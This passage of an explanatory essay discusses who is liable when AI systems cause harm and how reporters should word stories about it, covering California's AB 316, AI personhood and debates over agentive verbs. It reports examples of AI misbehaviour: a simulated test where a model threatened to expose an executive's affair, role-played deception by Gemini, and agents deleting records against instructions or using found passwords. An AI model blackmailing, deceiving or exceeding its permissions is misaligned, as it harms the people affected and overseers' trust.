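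Business groups objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes the change as clarifying which defences and evidence remain available. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or organisation was at fault. Victims still have to prove every part of their case.

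Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records in a way that no test had suggested was possible. Its developer cannot defend itself by telling the jury that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that the records were already damaged, that the deployer gave the agent access it didn't need, or that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the deletion. The foreseeability argument can bring back much of the defense that the law excludes, and it is the form Matthias's responsibility gap would take in a Californian court.

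The law should still make a difference to juries. Some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study blamed the AI without any prompting from a lawyer, and more would probably do so if a lawyer could encourage them. If part of the blame goes to another company, the victim at least has somebody to sue.

### Treating the AI like an employee

Schneier proposes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as a company is responsible for the writers it hires. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability, though that rule strictly doesn't cover AI, because an AI isn't a legal person. A court or legislature could extend it by analogy. The deployer would then bear the AI's whole share of the fault as well as its own, as the employer did for its employee in Spencer v. Johnson.

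The analogy between a chatbot and an employee would matter most when the company had been careful. An airline might test its chatbot thoroughly and check samples of its answers every week, and the chatbot might still misinform a passenger. If the law treats the chatbot only as a tool, a passenger who sues for negligence has to show that the airline was careless, and may fail. If a call-centre employee had carelessly given the same answer, the airline would usually be liable however well it had trained her.

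However, the analogy would also give companies new excuses. An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does outside the job, so a company could say that an agent that "went rogue" had acted outside its duties. Lawyers quoted by PYMNTS expect American courts to ask whether the deployer had authorised the agent's conduct, which would let companies make a similar argument. Under German law, an employer can even escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A legislature that wants to protect the airline's passenger could avoid these problems by making companies strictly liable for what their systems tell customers. The Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, so it didn't need the analogy with employees.

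### Could the AI itself be liable?

An AI could be a defendant only if the law made it a legal person, able to owe money and to be sued. Companies are legal persons, so a legal person doesn't have to be human. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed this. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

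Supporters can argue that holding the AI itself liable would give a victim one obvious defendant, with no need to trace an error through a chain of suppliers. It would also fill the responsibility gap when no human was at fault. The case is strongest for systems that have no owner. Farrar describes a possible network of AI agents that earn money, write software and create more agents after their makers have lost control of them. The Harvard researchers whose proposal she reports compare such systems to wolves, which medieval English communities tried to eliminate because nobody could answer for them.

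But someone who wins a judgment against an AI can collect only what the AI owns. If a company gives an agent an account with €10,000 and the agent causes a loss of €200,000, the victim can recover at most €10,000 from the agent. Unless the company is liable too, it keeps the profits and can launch another agent. Michael Duffy, a legal scholar whom the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, warns that personhood for AI could let those who profited from it avoid liability for the harm. Compulsory insurance could cover the remaining €190,000, but a legislature could require the company to buy that insurance without making the agent a person.

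Some recent proposals have a different purpose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that they gain from cooperating peacefully with people. A system that owned property could also pay damages, which partly answers the objection, but only if it had earned enough before it caused harm.

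Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. Courts were unlikely to grant AI personhood soon anyway, and the laws don't settle which company has to pay when an AI causes harm.

### Blaming the AI and blaming someone else

In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried the defence. The Hamm clinic seems to be the clearest example so far. Nobody has published a systematic count, and cases that settle leave no ruling, so the defence may be more common than these examples suggest.

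Blaming another party is more promising because the law often allows it. AB 316 expressly permits it, and the Berlin court accepted a version of it. In the song lyrics case, LG München I (2025) accepted the argument in principle but not on the facts. The argument can also fail even when the user consented. In March 2026, a US federal court provisionally blocked Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reports that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own. The case is on appeal.

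The excuse may work better outside court. In its first response to the consumer association, the clinic called the false titles a regrettable technical oversight. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, needed 15 months to win $650.88 in damages from an airline that had already admitted the mistake. Nobody knows how many customers with similar complaints give up.

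## When is it accurate to name the AI as the actor?

When judges refuse to let a company blame its chatbot, they are deciding who must pay. Reporters have to describe what happened, and sometimes a program did something nobody told it to do. In those cases, "the AI did it" can be accurate even though it is a poor legal defence. Linguists, philosophers and safety researchers disagree about how often it is accurate.

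### Why some linguists would replace the verbs

Bender and Inie build on a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers gave parts of their programs hopeful names, such as UNDERSTAND for the main loop. A researcher who uses such a name assumes what the research is supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

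Bender and Inie think journalists make the same mistake with verbs, since writing that a chatbot "lied" implies that it understood what it was communicating and chose to mislead. They recommend describing what people use a system for. A model may be "good for" drafting letters, but calling it "good at" drafting them suggests a skill. In a June 2026 guide in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they proposed replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" and "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", the phrase from the title of *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*.

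This advice rests on a view of how language models work. EPIC argues that human speakers know what message they want to convey, while a language model only produces likely words. Bender and Koller illustrated the point with an imaginary octopus, as Freire and colleagues describe. The octopus listens to messages between two stranded people until it can predict the replies, then impersonates one of them. It can make small talk, but it fails when a sensible answer depends on things it has never observed.

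Freire and colleagues also cite an experiment that complicates this view. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues don't think this amounts to understanding in the human sense. But today's agents also open files, run programs and read the results, so they are less cut off from the world than the octopus.

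Bender and Inie's case is strongest against words that attribute thoughts and feelings to AI. But "probabilistic automation denied the claim" still leaves out the insurer. To include the insurer, a writer has to ask another of their questions: who is using the system, and to do what? That question works well if the user decided what would happen, and less well if the software did something the user neither ordered nor expected.

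### Why others would keep them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing machines in terms of beliefs and goals. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how a person can predict a chess computer's moves. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to trace the physical processes inside the machine. Another, the design stance, is to follow the program's instructions and assume that it works as designed.

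Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex to predict from their design or physical state. Opponents did better by assuming that the computer had certain goals and information, and predicting that it would make the most rational move given them. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought it made no difference whether the computer "really" had beliefs, because the prediction is the same if one talks about stored information instead. The choice of stance is practical, and successful predictions justify it.

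A tester can predict what an AI agent will do from its goal and the information it has. If the agent is trying to finish a task and has found a password that would help, the tester should expect it to use the password unless something stops it. Nobody could predict that by reading the model's billions of parameters.

Some philosophers argue that certain AI systems can have beliefs and desires, not only that it is useful to describe them that way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply this for language agents, which are programs that store goals and plans as ordinary sentences and act on them. One such theory says that thinking takes place in an inner language, which for these programs is English. Theories that tie belief more closely to human psychology might exclude them.

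In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes three conditions for saying that a system chooses freely. It must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. An adult signing a contract normally meets all three, but a sleepwalker doesn't. List argues that being a computer does not rule a system out, but he does not try to settle whether any current AI meets the conditions.

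Safety researchers have a more practical reason to keep the AI as the subject of some sentences. Hou and colleagues gave some of their readers alarming articles, including a 2025 report by Anthropic on simulated tests. In one test, the company's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors, though nobody had told it to blackmail him. Models from several companies behaved similarly.

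The researchers designed the simulations to push models to their limits, so they contributed to the result. But a reporter who wrote that a tester had blackmailed the executive would be wrong. That wording would also lead readers to blame one person's conduct for a fault shared by several companies' models. The UK institute's report on agents that acted against outsiders raises the same difficulty outside a simulation.

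However, taking the intentional stance toward a machine does not make it blameworthy. Dennett wrote that people can take this stance toward a computer whether or not it is a moral agent. He also thought that the useful stance depends on a person's role. Someone playing against the computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. People who want to know what an AI agent may do next are in the opponent's position, while those who want to know why it was able to do harm are closer to the redesigner and have to ask who chose the design.

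### "Deleted" needs less evidence than "lied"

A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but showing that it lied requires evidence that it thought something was true and was trying to make someone believe otherwise.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this evidence is hard to get. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty test, in which it was a secret service agent and the president asked about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers told models in such scenarios that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always did.

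The result was different when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. It was then very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, and the researchers think the instruction had changed what Gemini took to be true. A reporter could have written "Gemini lied" in both cases and might have been wrong both times.

Hou and colleagues also separate the doer from the verb. They illustrate this with four versions of one sentence.

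| | Human-like verb | Plainer verb |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the doer | "AI is crafting content." | "AI is producing content." |
| AI as a tool | "AI is being used to craft content." | "AI is being used to produce content." |

An editor can therefore change the verb, the doer, or both. None of the four versions names a person, so an editor who wants readers to know who is responsible has to add that party.

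### Blame as a clue

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026), business school researchers at the University of Victoria, agree that an AI can't be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. But they think scholars who dismiss public blame of AI as scapegoating are discarding information about what failed. They sort this blame into three types.

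| Type of blame | Typical complaint | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Designers or deployers did not explain the system |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | Somebody moved authority from people to the system |
| Condemnation | "the AI is unethical" | The design, training or use violated a shared norm |

Suppose nurses complain that a hospital's software overrides them. If managers treat this as a complaint about having less control, they can ask who removed the nurses' power to override the software, and may trace the change to a product setting or one of their own decisions. If they dismiss it as hostility to technology, they will learn nothing from it. Killoran and Park add that investigators of air accidents and harmful drugs can rarely trace every cause either, yet people assign responsibility for decisions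 about design and use.

Their article is an opinion piece, and they haven't tested whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right people. There is also little to ensure that the blame returns to those people. The managers who would have to act on the nurses' complaint may be the ones it embarrasses.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that blame tends to fall on individual users instead. OpenAI's notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" leaves the checking to the reader, and makers of companion chatbots publish similar warnings. Drawing on research into climate debates, they suggest that public attention is limited, so arguments about personal conduct crowd out arguments about companies and laws. In most of their examples, people were blamed from the start,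 but the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment often moved blame from an AI to a user or victim. Blaming an AI is therefore most useful when a court, regulator or reporter with the power to ask questions follows up.

### Four questions for a sentence about AI

Together, these positions suggest four questions for a writer who is about to make an AI the subject of a sentence:

- Which step did the system select?
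- Who could have prevented it?
- Who knew that it might happen?
- Who gained from using the system this way?

A writer can fairly name the AI as the actor if it selected one of several possible steps and no person had already chosen that step. A filter that deletes every message containing a certain word doesn't meet this condition, because a person chose the deletion by writing the rule. The condition is easier to meet than List's, since it doesn't require beliefs or goals.

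The questions about prevention, knowledge and gain help a writer decide which people or organisations to add. Gaining from a system isn't wrong in itself, but it gives a company a reason to accept risks. Reporters can also often find out who gained before anyone admits they knew.

In the allergy scenario from Hou and colleagues' survey, a customer has a life-threatening reaction after a restaurant's chatbot answers a question about allergies. The model selected the words, but the restaurant could have stopped the chatbot from answering such questions, and its supplier could probably have blocked the topic. The supplier should have known that language models sometimes invent facts. The restaurant knew its ingredients and saved staff time by using the chatbot. Because the restaurant chose to answer customers this way, it makes sense to treat the answer as the restaurant's own, as the judges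 did with Air Canada and the Hamm clinic.

A denied insurance claim is harder to describe. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. According to Killoran and Park, the families allege that the algorithm systematically denied necessary care, and that the company knew it was wrong 90 per cent of the time and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

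The two sides therefore dispute, among other things, which step the system selected. A reporter who writes "AI denied the claims" accepts one side's answer and leaves out the insurer. Killoran and Park do this when they write that doctors had approved the care "but nH Predict denied it", before giving the company's version. In either version, UnitedHealth could have prevented the denials, and an insurer saves money when it doesn't pay for care.

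Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a test database and tells it to leave the live customer records alone, but the agent deletes them. The agent exceeded its instructions by choosing a step she had explicitly ruled out. The engineer's employer could have prevented the deletion by giving the agent a login that covered only the test database, and the agent's maker could have required a person to confirm deletions. Whether either knew of the risk depends on earlier incidents. The employer gained by saving labour, and the maker gained by selling the agent.

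The table applies Hou and colleagues' two editing strategies to the three stories.

| Original | With a different verb | With a different doer |
|---|---|---|
| "Chatbot lied about nuts." | "Chatbot gave wrong answer about nuts." | "Restaurant gave customer wrong allergy advice through its chatbot." |
| "AI denied patients' care." | "AI recommended against patients' care." | "UnitedHealth refused to pay for patients' care." |
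| "Rogue AI agent destroyed firm's records." | "AI agent deleted firm's records against instructions." | "Engineer deleted firm's records using AI agent." |

Whether to change the verb or the subject depends on the story. The restaurant story needs a new subject, because changing only the verb would still leave the restaurant out. In the insurance story, changing only the verb would favour UnitedHealth, whose defence is that the algorithm only gave guidance. UnitedHealth is the better subject because both sides accept that it made the coverage decisions or was responsible for them. The story can then give both accounts of what the algorithm did.

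For the deleted records, changing the doer would make the sentence false and blame the person who had tried to prevent the loss. The better choice is to change the verb and add a sentence: "The firm had given the agent a login that could delete them." Killoran and Park cite a 2026 news report about a similar real dispute. The press blamed an AI coding bot for outages at Amazon's cloud business, while Amazon blamed user error. To choose between these accounts, a reader would need to know what the users had told the agent, what access it had, and who had approved that access.

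### What a better sentence can't do

Replacing "AI" with a company's name can create the same problem, because it also treats many people as one actor. "UnitedHealth refused to pay" combines the executives who adopted the algorithm, the managers who decided how closely reviewers had to follow it, and the reviewers. The company's name is enough for a patient who wants to sue, but a regulator who wants to change the practice has to know who made which decision. In the restaurant story, naming only the restaurant leaves out the supplier, whose other customers may be using the same faulty chatbot. If that is likely, the story should name the supplier near the top.

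Naming everyone involved makes a headline too long. "AI denied patients' care" has four words, but a version that includes the insurer, the algorithm, the families' allegation and the company's reply needs about thirty, too many for a phone notification. Often the simplest fix is a possessive. "Restaurant's chatbot gave wrong allergy advice" and "Firm's AI agent deleted customer records" each include the deployer with one extra word. The article's opening paragraph can then explain what the software did, and later paragraphs can cover the supply chain.

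Bender and Inie admit that their rewordings may feel awkward at first, but say that people get used to new phrases if writers keep using them. That may happen with "automation" but seems unlikely with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which is also too vague to tell readers what the software did. Editors would probably gain more by naming an organisation, though the experiments on wording don't show how much this would change readers' judgments of an AI story.

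The responsible party may also be unknown when the story appears. A cautious editor then has a reason to write "AI", because a company can sue for libel and an AI can't. A better solution is to state what is unknown, as in "the employer has not said whose software it used".

Eleven days passed between the strike on the school in Minab and the first report that officers had used outdated data. On the first day, a careful reporter could have written that a missile had hit a school and that nobody had yet explained how the school had become a target. Editors have to return to such a story when an explanation emerges.
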